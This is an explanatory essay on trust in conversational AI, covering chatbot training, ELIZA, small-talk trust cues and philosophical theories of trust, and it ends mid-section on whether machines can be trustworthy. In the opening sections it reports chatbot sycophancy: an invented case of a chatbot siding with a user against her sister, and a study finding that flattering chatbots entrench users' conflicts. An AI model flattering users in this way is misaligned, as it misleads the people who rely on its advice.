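# Trust and trustworthiness in conversational AI

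## What are conversational systems, and why does trust in them raise a question?

A conversational system, or chatbot, is software that holds an open-ended exchange in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. People use chatbots to write code and look things up, but they also confide in them, ask them for advice, and act on the answers. Philosophers disagree about whether these people trust the software or merely rely on it, and whether software could ever deserve trust.

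In an invented example, Ruth has fallen out with her sister Anna over the care of their father. She types out the story for the chatbot she normally uses for work emails. The chatbot replies that her anger makes sense, that she has carried more than her share, and that she might tell Anna she needs some distance. It offers to draft the message. Ruth changes two words and sends it, and the sisters do not speak for a month. Nothing in the reply is plainly false, but the chatbot has only Ruth's account and does not ask about Anna's side.

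*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a study in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a flattering version were more convinced afterward that they had been right, and less willing to resolve the conflict, than those who used a version that did not flatter.

### How makers build a chatbot

The system that replied to Ruth was built in several stages, starting with learning from text. A neural network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next word would have had a higher probability. After trillions of such predictions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. It has also learned a good deal about quarrels between sisters,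 because people often write about them. But at this stage it only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because questions often come in lists.

So the makers write or collect conversations in which an assistant responds well, and tune the model on them with the same kind of training. After that, the model tends to answer when someone asks a question.

Next comes preference training. The model produces two answers to the same message, and a person, or another model standing in for people, picks the better one. From many such choices the makers fit a scoring model. A common version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

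P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer leads by a point, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. The makers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The score estimates how much a rater would like the answer on reading it. In mathematics or programming, makers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. No such check exists for the advice about Anna, so an answer can please the rater without helping the person who asked.

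The makers also choose a persona for the chatbot, with a name, a tone, a degree of warmth, and a set of things it will decline to do. Some of this comes from the training just described, and some from written instructions that the software places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see them. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can write its own instructions, so the same model can serve as a bank's help desk in one product and a flirtatious companion in another.

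The last component is memory across sessions. The model's weights usually do not change while Ruth types. Within one conversation, the model works from the text so far. To carry anything over to the next conversation, the surrounding software saves notes or old transcripts and inserts parts of them into the text the model processes. If Ruth comes back a week later and the chatbot's reply includes a question about how things are with Anna, the software has retrieved a line about Anna.

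### Relational AI

Relational AI means a conversational system designed or used to maintain a relationship with a person, for instance as a companion, coach or adviser. Some products are built only for this. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes companion apps as having names, personalities and memories, and many let the customer set everything from the voice to whether the companion can flirt. The definition equally covers systems built for other purposes that people come to use this way, such as the office chatbot that Ruth told about her sister.

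Her route seems to be the common one. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey from May 2026, found that 27% of adult internet users in the United States had used a language model for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. Of this group, 83% had used ChatGPT, and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built for companionship. In the same group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, which amounts to about one in seven adult internet users in the country.

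The 27% should be read with care because amusing oneself was among the purposes that qualified someone as a "companion user", which is a low bar. The methodology published with *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) lists 1,000 such users among 4,031 members of online panels, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults a narrower question in February 2026. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they used them for companionship.

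In the Elon University group, 46% had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in the information and advice they got, and 31% had that much trust that their conversations stayed private. Yet 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, so at least some of them confided in a system without much trust that it would keep what they said private.

### ELIZA

People began confiding in software long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote what is now regarded as the first chatbot. The program, described in *ELIZA* (1966), scanned a typed sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and applied two rules, one to split the sentence around the keyword and one to reassemble the pieces into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the first rule found "you" and "me" and isolated the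 word between them, and the second returned "What makes you think I hate you". Any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" could become "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant. If the program found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or reworked something the user had typed earlier.

The best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who lets the patient lead and mostly repeats the patient's own words. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker and preserves their "sense of being heard and understood" whether or not it is true.

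The story that made ELIZA famous concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on the program over a long period and, he wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), knew she was talking to a machine. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He cited this at the time as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion, but by 1976 it alarmed him. He wrote in his book that year that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a passage reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024).

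The anecdote is weak evidence. It concerns one person, whom the Eliza Archaeology project has tried and failed to identify, and people don't have to be deluded to dislike typing about their private lives in front of an employer. The phenomenon is nevertheless known as the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1995 as the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. By that definition, the effect can occur in users who know the program is not a person, as the secretary did and Ruth does.

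Accounts differ on what Weizenbaum intended. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* says he wanted to demonstrate a technical capacity and that the human reaction was not part of his plan. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he meant to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one. It also argues that a copy by another programmer, Bernie Cosell, spread through universities and produced the confusion Weizenbaum had hoped to study. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper gives the second account some support, since its stated aim is to explain the program so plainly that readers stop finding it intelligent.

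Weizenbaum spent much of his later life warning against uses like Ruth's of her chatbot. When the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby proposed computer programs as therapists, Weizenbaum called the practice "an obscene idea". John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered that it would be moral if it cured people. The dispute was a personal rupture, as Smithsonian magazine describes it, but it was also a disagreement about whether good results were enough to justify the practice. McCarthy thought they were, while Weizenbaum thought that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they could.

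### Small talk as a method

By 2000, two other MIT researchers, Justine Cassell and Timothy Bickmore, were working in the opposite direction. They wanted people to trust software more, and tried to achieve this through ordinary manners such as greetings, small talk and polite goodbyes. *External Manifestations of Trustworthiness in the Interface* (Cassell and Bickmore, 2000) addresses how to make technology look trustworthy. It sets aside how to make technology actually trustworthy, for which they thought the designer's morals were the only guide. They worried that they were tricking people, but watching users reassured them that nobody took the system for a living thing. They also doubted that such signals could get users to give up their credit card numbers any more successfully than a stranger on the street might, although strangers do sometimes succeed.

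Rea was a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen. Its software kept a running score of Rea's closeness to the customer, and each topic required a minimum score. Before asking what the customer could afford, Rea would remark that Boston had become expensive, which raised the score and led the conversation towards money. For much of this small talk, the software ignored the content of the customer's answer and registered only that the customer had said something.

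Bickmore and Cassell (2001), in *Relational Agents*, tested whether this worked. Eighteen people, mostly students, pretended to be looking for a flat in Boston. A hidden experimenter controlled Rea, following scripts identical to what the software would have produced, so that faulty speech recognition would not spoil the comparison. Rea kept to business with some participants and also made small talk with others. It showed everyone two flats. The second had the right number of bedrooms but cost 50% more than the participant had said they could pay, and Rea described the price as negotiable. Participants then filled in a standard trust questionnaire and stated what they would pay for the second flat.

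Bickmore and Cassell had expected small talk to raise trust generally, but it made essentially no difference among introverts. Among extroverts it raised trust significantly, though only to about the level that introverts reached without it. It had no significant effect on what people were willing to pay. With eighteen people spread over two scripts and two personality types, each group averaged four or five members, so the result about extroverts is fragile. The lack of effect on willingness to pay is also hard to interpret, because nobody was spending any money. The study remains interesting because the two versions of Rea offered the same flats at the same prices, but one of them made small talk. Small talk was a trust cue, a feature that leads people to judge a system trustworthy, and here it carried no information about whether Rea was a good agent.

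### The vocabulary of trust

The truster is the one who trusts (Ruth, in the invented case), and the trustee is the one trusted (her chatbot). Reliance is acting or planning on the assumption that someone or something will do a certain thing, as Ruth does when she counts on the chatbot to turn her notes into a decent email. On most accounts, trust is an attitude that involves reliance plus some further factor, but philosophers disagree about what that factor is. Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. The trust here is Ruth's attitude, while any trustworthiness would be a property of the chatbot, which it would have even if nobody trusted it.

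We also usually trust someone to do a particular task, so Ruth's good experience with emails is little evidence that the chatbot can advise her well on family quarrels. Trust involves risk too. If the chatbot gets an email wrong, she can fix it, but a wrong judgement about Anna may end her relationship with her sister.

Psychologists draw slightly different distinctions. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, the trustworthiness people perceive in it, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. Ruth's impression that the chatbot is wise is perceived trustworthiness, her readiness to rely on it is trust, and her pressing "send" is trusting behaviour. These can diverge. The paper cites early evidence that some people who call AI untrustworthy still revise their moral judgements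 on its advice.

Trust can be warranted in two senses. It is justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when the trustee is trustworthy. Suppose Ruth had taken the chatbot's advice on a dozen earlier disagreements, had checked each time with the other person, and had found it fair. Her trust would be justified. If the makers had since altered the model so that it sided with whoever was typing, her trust would no longer be well-grounded, but it would still be justified until she had some sign of the change. Now suppose instead that she trusts the chatbot only because it is kind to her and remembers Anna's name, and that it happens to be an excellent adviser. Her trust would then be well-grounded, but she would lack good evidence for it.

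Kindness and a good memory for one's troubles require a friend's attention, so they are some evidence, though imperfect, that the friend cares. A chatbot's makers can build in both with a line in the persona's instructions and a file of saved notes. Ruth is therefore judging her adviser partly by features that someone else chose, possibly because people like them.

This leaves three questions. Can anyone trust a machine the way Ruth might trust a friend, or does it only make sense to rely on one? Do the chatbots people use seem more or less trustworthy than they are, and by how much? And can designers make a conversational system trustworthy, rather than give it only the signs of trustworthiness, as Cassell and Bickmore tried to do?

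## What does trust add to reliance?

If Ruth's alarm clock stops in the night, she will be late and annoyed, but she won't feel betrayed, as she might well if a friend had promised to wake her and then didn't bother. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier used this difference to separate trust from reliance, arguing that trust leaves us open to betrayal and not only to disappointment. Most philosophers writing on trust have followed her.

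We can also rely on other people without trusting them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier remarks that if he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down.

Suppose Ruth knows that her tax adviser is careless, but also that a careful colleague audits every return before it goes out. She can plan on her return being right without trusting the adviser. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." In her example, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. People still buy food there because they have to eat, and they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

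The betrayal test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they suspect will misuse it, hoping that their trust will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such parents are likely to feel disappointment rather than betrayal if he misuses the car. The test also shows that trust and reliance differ without settling the main question of what a trustee must be like for betrayal to be possible.

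### Trust as a good bet

On the simplest view, trust adds nothing to reliance. For the sociologist Diego Gambetta and others, trusting someone means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, and a trustworthy person is one who will do what they are relied on to do, for whatever reason. This view works well for dealings between strangers. Someone buying a second-hand phone from a seller with four hundred good reviews knows nothing of the seller's feelings and needs to know only how likely the sale is to go well.

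But this view implies that Ruth's adviser is trustworthy if fear of the auditor is enough to make him careful. The philosopher Karen Jones, who named such theories "risk-assessment views", objects that they do not distinguish trust from reliance. A defender could accept that and deny that the distinction matters, but would then have to explain why people react so differently when a friend fails them than when a clock does.

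The political scientist Russell Hardin thought trust requires a bit more. In his account, trustworthy people want their relationship with the truster to continue, which gives them a reason to treat the truster's interests as part of their own. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest. The account fits an adviser who depends on repeat business, since a client can work out where the adviser's self-interest lies without knowing much else about him.

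The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Hardin's account with the example of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He therefore has an interest in maintaining the relationship, and he looks after enough of the women's interests to do so. The women also have an interest in not being the objects of his fantasies, but he can ignore that interest as long as they don't know. By Hardin's definition he seems to be trustworthy, but he is only reliable, and the women would say he wasn't trustworthy if they knew why they had their jobs.

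Friendship also poses a problem for Hardin's view. Matthew Bennett points out in *Demoralising Trust* that when we trust a friend to give us the benefit of the doubt, we expect him to do it because he thinks well of us, not because the friendship is useful to him.

### Goodwill

For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards oneself, rather than on their habits, their fear, or a motive that has nothing to do with oneself. Her first definition of trust is accepted vulnerability to another person's possible but unexpected ill will. This gives a natural explanation of betrayal. If Ruth counts on a friend to give her a wake-up call out of concern for her, and he doesn't call because he doesn't care, she has missed the call and was also wrong about what she meant to him.

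In Baier's analysis, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. The limits of that discretion matter as much as B's goodwill. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well. Someone who confides her troubles in a friend trusts the friend to listen and to keep them private, but usually not to deal with their source.

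Discretion also makes trust dangerous. We have to let surgeons and plumbers decide what needs doing, so a negligent or malicious one can pass off the damage as an honest judgement that turned out badly. The truster is also exposed to harm she has not noticed yet.

Baier adds a moral test for trust, that the relationship should survive each side's discovery of what the other is relying on. A marriage in which the husband relies on his wife's fear of him fails this test, because once she realises this she has a motive to work against him. If they rely on each other's love, finding out is more likely to strengthen the relationship.

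Jones's early account, from 1996, also begins with goodwill. She describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that they will be moved to act by the thought that we are counting on them. She added the expectation because people sometimes don't want our trust. They can hardly object to our thinking that they mean well, so they must be objecting to our counting on them.

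Goodwill may not be necessary for trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that a patient can trust a doctor simply because she is professional. Relying on someone's goodwill also seems insufficient for trust, as Richard Holton argued in 1994 using the example of a confidence trickster. The trickster relies on his victim's goodwill, since a less kind person would not hand over the money, but he does not trust his victim. Zac Cogley answers this objection by saying that the truster must believe the other person owes them goodwill, which the trickster does not believe.

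Jones gave up her theory because of a further problem, the meaning of "goodwill". If goodwill means friendly feeling, the theory leaves out the doctor. If it also includes conscientiousness and common decency, it covers any decent motive, even one that has nothing to do with the truster, and the theory can no longer explain why a failure of trust feels personal.

### Obligation and character

Perhaps the trustee needs moral motives rather than warm ones. Philip Nickel holds that when we trust people to do something, we think they are morally obliged to do it and expect the obligation to motivate them. On this view, the trickster does not trust his victim, because he does not think the victim is obliged to pay him. The view also explains why people feel entitled to complain when they have been let down.

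But we often trust people to do more than they are obliged to do. Bennett imagines organising a conference with a colleague whom he trusts to do a good job, which includes taking an interest in the talks and thinking about how to introduce the speakers. If the colleague did only the minimum, he would break no obligation, but Bennett might stop trusting him.

Bennett's other example is a friendship that fades. After Andrea spends a year abroad, her close friend Ben no longer laughs at her jokes or shares her interests. He tries to revive the friendship, fails, explains himself kindly and withdraws. She had trusted him to remain her friend, and he has disappointed that trust. Yet it is hard to name a duty he has broken, since he owed her a friend's attention only while they were friends, and faking it would have been dishonest. If Bennett is right, trust can fail painfully without anyone having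 done wrong, which is also a problem for any theory that treats every failure of trust as a betrayal.

Nancy Nyquist Potter instead treats trustworthiness as a character trait. She describes a fully trustworthy person as someone we can count on, because of the sort of person they are, to take care of what others entrust to them. Following Aristotle, she thinks they do this neither too little nor too much, so they would not help hide a murder just because somebody trusted them to. Her account works best for people who are dependable towards everyone, including those they have just met.

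Jones objects that two people may count on us for incompatible things, in which case we must be untrustworthy towards one of them. If trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and no situation can require us to show a vice. Potter fairly replies that letting one person down in a forced choice does not make someone an untrustworthy person. This reply works only if we distinguish two senses of "untrustworthy", one about a person's whole character and the other about whether a particular truster can count on them for a particular thing.

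### Commitment

Holton focuses on the truster's attitude rather than the trustee's motives. We can treat people as objects to predict and manage, or we can treat them as responsible for what they do, which he calls the participant stance. For Holton, trusting someone means relying on them while taking that stance, and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. One of his examples is the trust fall, in which people let themselves drop backwards into others' arms. He argues that we can decide to trust others in this way before we firmly believe they will catch us.

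Katherine Hawley objected that the participant stance is too common to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Her partner might come to rely on her to make dinner every night while treating her as a fully responsible person. But she has not taken this on and doesn't want to, so he would not be justified in feeling betrayed if she didn't make dinner one evening. Holton's account describes the reaction that goes with trust but does little to explain when that reaction is justified.

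On Hawley's own account, from 2014, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Her example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes, is a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he is bad at judging quantities. If she eats his leftovers every day, she relies on him but does not trust him. But suppose they enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says she is looking forward to it. If he then brings nothing, it seems reasonable for her to expect an apology.

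The commitment can be implicit rather than promised, come with a job, or be one the person would rather not have. Motive does not matter, so a tax adviser who works carefully only because he fears losing his licence can be trustworthy in that respect. Hawley's *How To Be Trustworthy* (2019) describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which means taking care over which ones to accept as well as keeping them. An adviser who takes on forty clients when he has time for twenty already fails to meet this standard, however hard he works.

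Hawley's account has the advantage of covering distrust. In her view, we distrust people when we believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. This allows for the many cases in which we neither trust nor distrust someone, such as a stranger who has no reason to bring us lunch. Goodwill theories explain distrust less well, because we can distrust a man for being careless without suspecting him of ill will.

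Hawley's indifference to motive is a problem, though. In Bennett's example, Charlie agrees to have dinner with him on Thursday, forgets, and then accepts an invitation from David for the same evening. Bennett knows that David was inviting her to the same dinner, so Bennett can be confident that she will turn up as agreed, but that won't show she is trustworthy. He concludes that the commitment must also move the person to act. The commitment may be an undertaking or a psychological attachment, such as Ben's to his friendship with Andrea while it lasted.

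The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Kirton's counterexample of an enlisted sailor who was struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers sat in lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first. They kept to it, nearly letting him drown, and he felt betrayed. Hawley could say that the sailor was relying on a deeper commitment to save whoever was in most danger. But if we can always find some commitment that fits the feeling of betrayal, appealing to commitments doesn't explain much.

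Hawley doubted that her distinction applied to groups such as companies, and thought we may rely on them without trusting them. In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) agrees that those who speak of trusting groups bear the burden of proof, but argues that a commitment account can meet it.

### Being counted on

In Jones's later work, a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. Their underlying motive may be love, duty or conscientiousness, but not indifference or ill will, since an indifferent person would not see our need as a reason. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit defend a similar view. Such a view makes sense of asking a stranger on a train to watch one's bag, because the request gives her a particular reason to guard it that she didn't have before.

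Responsiveness requires the trustee to know about the trust, but Baier thought that people often trust others who don't know it. The theory also seems to let manipulation count as trust again. Bennett describes someone who needs a colleague to cover for an inexcusable absence and tells him, "I could lose my job if you don't make excuses for me". The colleague responds to being counted on, as the theory requires, but the person asking is exploiting his soft heart rather than trusting him. Mere responsiveness wouldn't satisfy Andrea either, because if Ben came to dinner only because she was counting on him, he would be coming out of charity.

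In the 2012 paper *Trustworthiness*, Jones adds a stronger notion, which she calls rich trustworthiness. A person may be dependable in some matter but give no sign of it, so people who need help never think to ask. Richly trustworthy people reliably signal what others can count on them for. A richly trustworthy adviser tells Ruth that he can handle her salary and savings but that she should ask someone else about the flat in Spain. The signals have to be accurate, so someone who wrongly appears willing and able to help with everything falls short, even if he does some things very well.

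### Trust without questions

All the accounts so far take the object of trust to be a person, or at least an agent. Jones wrote in 1996 that one can trust only things with wills, though she counted firms and government bodies among them. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can have another form of trust towards things like a rope or the ground. We trust something in this sense when we rely on it and put the question of its reliability out of mind.

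He describes the attitude as two dispositions, one to accept straight away that the thing will do its job and the other to turn aside doubts about whether to accept this. Neither is absolute. One uneven paving stone does not end a walker's trust in the pavement, but an earthquake may. Distrust is an active habit of questioning, as when someone tests each step across a muddy field.

Nguyen's best evidence is a car crash in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he would have given the same estimate of their goodwill and responsiveness. But he could no longer stop worrying about them. He had lost what is ordinarily called trust, which was neither his reliance on other drivers nor his beliefs about their motives. Novice climbers go through the opposite change. They may know that modern ropes hardly ever break and still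 be unable to stop thinking about the rope. To build their trust in it, one trainer has them jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them.

A rope has no obligations to anyone, so Nguyen needs an explanation of betrayal that doesn't depend on them. He suggests that we let the things we trust feed directly into our thinking and movement, much as our own memory does. When such a thing fails, we feel alienated, as if part of ourselves had stopped responding to us. That is why we react more sharply to a computer mouse that starts moving by itself than to a collapsing bookshelf, which merely annoys us.

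Critics can answer that talk of betrayal by the ground is a metaphor. Nguyen replies that even a metaphor must pick out some likeness. He does not claim that objects betray us as people do, or that we can morally criticise objects. Others also hold that we can trust objects. Tallant argues that people really do trust ladders to hold their weight, and Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses that comes before we can form justified beliefs.

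The more serious limitation is that an account of the unquestioning attitude explains a lot about the truster but very little about what deserves trust, since a swindler's victim fully has this attitude toward the swindler. Nguyen presents it as one form of trust among others, so one can accept the account and still treat goodwill or commitment as conditions on trusting a person.

### Why close monitoring is said to crowd out trust

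Suppose someone trusts a friend to drive the car straight home after work, but then secretly follows him the whole way to make sure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how monitoring can end trust. The person following has stopped trusting the friend, even if the friend takes the shortest route and never notices.

Checking on someone conflicts with trusting them, partly because trust involves accepting some vulnerability, and someone who checks is trying to remove it. Trust also involves leaving the other person some discretion. Baier describes a husband who concludes that only the fear of penalties keeps his wife to her duties. Baier says that if he has any sense, he will cut his wife's freedom of action to almost nothing, and by then he is relying on his threats instead of trusting her. In Nguyen's sense of trust, the conflict is a matter of definition, because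 this kind of trust excludes checking whether something will do its job.

Whether trust conflicts with monitoring depends on the theory of trust, however. On a risk-assessment view, monitoring should increase trust, because it lowers the risk of relying on someone. Hawley's definition also allows checking, since Ruth could believe that her adviser has a commitment, rely on him to meet it, and still read through the return. These arguments are about what counts as trust, and whether watching people makes them less dependable is a separate, empirical question.

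Some precautions are compatible with trust on any account of it. Parents who insure the car before lending it to their teenager limit the damage from a crash without interfering with how he drives, whereas secretly following him would be an attempt to stop him from driving badly. Checks made beforehand are also compatible with trust. A climber can inspect a rope carefully and then stop thinking about it. Nobody has said exactly where, between these precautions and following the teenager, monitoring becomes incompatible with trust.

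Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. She thought it might be wiser not to examine trust until some distrust has appeared, although she admitted that this is a risky bet on the justice of the system one lives in. In later work, as *Baier's Hume* summarises it, she counted as faults both constant checking and trust so excessive that nobody dares to check anything for fear of giving offence.

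### What each account asks of a trustee

Some philosophers therefore conclude that "trust" covers several different attitudes, though most are still looking for a single account that unifies them. Some, including Kelsall (2024) in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, even dispute the assumption that trust involves reliance. The table lists what each account requires of a trustee besides the ability to do the job.

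| Account | Proponent | What the trustee must have |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Gambetta | No particular motive, as long as the trustee is likely enough to act |
| Encapsulated interest | Hardin | Interests, including an interest in continuing the relationship |
| Goodwill | Baier, early Jones | Goodwill towards the truster or what the truster hands over |
| Moral obligation | Nickel | A moral obligation to act, and a readiness to be moved by it |
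| Virtue | Potter | A settled character that takes proper care of what others entrust |
| Readiness to feel betrayed | Holton | No particular motive, but responsibility for their own actions |
| Commitment | Hawley | A commitment, which they meet from any motive |
| Commitment as motive | Bennett | A commitment that moves them to act |
| Responsiveness | Later Jones | Responsiveness to being counted on; for rich trustworthiness, also reliable signals of what others can count on them for |
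| Unquestioning attitude | Nguyen | None of these |

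## Is it a mistake to speak of trusting a machine?

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group used "trustworthy" to mean lawful, ethical and robust, and applied the word to the technology itself as well as to the people and organisations behind it. Many philosophers of trust found this use of the word strange, because they think a trustee needs motives, commitments or responsibilities.

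The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, objected the same week. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. He dismissed their guiding idea as "conceptual nonsense": "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)" (reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

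Metzinger also thought industry had invented the phrase as marketing, "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) separates this political complaint from the conceptual one. Whether the phrase is coherent does not depend on whether companies use it to put off regulation or regulators use it honestly.

The one reason Metzinger gives alongside his conceptual claim is political. He points out that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy corporation or government behave unethically. That is true, but it does not show that the machine itself can't be trustworthy, since an honest driver can unknowingly work for a bank robber. His example also seems to conflict with the claim that only humans can be untrustworthy, since a corporation is not a human, though perhaps he meant the people who run it.

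He later softened his position a little. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (2020), he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, still saw "fundamental conceptual problems" in calling a technology trustworthy, but they found the Commission's emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

### What people say

Everett and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants found "I trust the AI" natural but "I trust the number five" unnatural. If "trustworthy AI" were strictly nonsense, the two sentences should sound equally odd. Everett and colleagues also cite a survey of 48,340 people, almost half of whom were willing to trust AI. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government and Social Media* (2026) quotes the makers of another international survey, who found that 58% of people trust chatbots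 more than their elected representatives, although this may reflect distrust of representatives more than trust in chatbots.

Such answers are ambiguous, because someone who says they trust a tool may only mean that it works well. Feelings of betrayal are better evidence that people do more than rely on a machine. When the maker of the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play in February 2023, many users said they felt betrayed, though much of their anger was at the company.

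So some people probably do trust software, in the philosophers' sense of the word. That doesn't show their trust is fitting. Someone who is terrified of a grass snake is really afraid, but the fear doesn't fit its object, because grass snakes are harmless. Ruth could likewise trust her chatbot, and feel betrayed by it, even if it lacks whatever would make those attitudes appropriate. The evidence about usage therefore counts against Metzinger's word "nonsense", but it doesn't rule out that trusting a machine is a mistake.

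### Ryan's argument

Metzinger's article states this conclusion without arguing for it at any length. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, supplies an argument by sorting theories of trust into three families. Affective accounts are goodwill theories such as Baier's, normative accounts require the trustee to live up to what they ought to do, and rational accounts are the risk-assessment views, on which trust is only a prediction. The argument then goes as follows:

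1. On affective accounts, a trustee must be moved by goodwill and by the thought that someone is counting on them, which takes feelings.
2. AI has no feelings.
3. On normative accounts, a trustee must be morally responsible, and so an appropriate target of blame.
4. AI is not morally responsible for what it does.
5. AI can meet the conditions of rational accounts, but these describe reliance rather than trust.
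6. Therefore we can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and since only something that can be trusted can be worthy of trust, AI cannot be trustworthy.

Ryan grants that we can have confidence in AI, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he argues that it can't betray us, just as his dog doesn't betray him by tearing up the couch.

He also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and tells Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, and won't let him take the wheel. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that accusing Johnny of betrayal would be unfair, because the program left Johnny no alternative.

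Ryan's argument depends on his claim that rational accounts of trust describe only reliance. Without it, he would have shown only that AI meets the conditions of the rational accounts and fails those of the other two families of theory. He takes his main reasons for the claim from Onora O'Neill. The first is that people sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken their word before, so trust can go further than a record of reliability would justify. The second is that competent people with the same evidence should agree about who is reliable but may disagree about whom to trust. A defender of the rational account could reply to the first that a good treaty changes what the enemy stands to gain, so signing it is rational despite the enemy's record.

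The three families also leave out Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, which requires neither feelings nor responsibility in the thing trusted, yet is more than a prediction, as his loss of trust in other drivers showed. Ryan does consider Coeckelbergh's related proposal that we can have "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to us as social beings, and answers that this would be misplaced trust. But trust is misplaced only if its object falls short of the relevant standard, and Ryan and Coeckelbergh disagree about what that standard is.

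### Who takes the blame

Ryan also objects that calling AI trustworthy treats it as something that could answer for its failures, and so relieves its makers of responsibility. Some philosophers already argue that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan finds this absurd in the case of cars. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer can't excuse itself by saying that the car made its own decision. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whose argument Freiman summarises, also uses the car industry as her model. Companies there answer for their products, and she sees no reason to treat software differently.

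Even if Ryan is right about the effects, they would show that talk of trusting machines is harmful, not that it is false. Responsibility also may not have to move in this way. Patients trust a hospital's nurses, and the hospital still has to pay when a nurse is negligent.

The evidence on this point is indirect. Everett and colleagues describe a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them. But those people were users of the AI rather than its makers, and the study varied the help they got, not whether anyone called the AI trustworthy.

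Ryan's related worry, that talk of trust leads people to see machines as human, has somewhat better support. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 470 people either watched a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. The experiment tested the word "companion" rather than "trustworthy", but it shows that a few minutes of description can change how strongly people believe that language models have mental capacities.

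### Guide dogs and hospitals

Metzinger's claim that only humans can be trustworthy seems too strong. Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who point out that people also trust guide dogs, institutions and prostheses.

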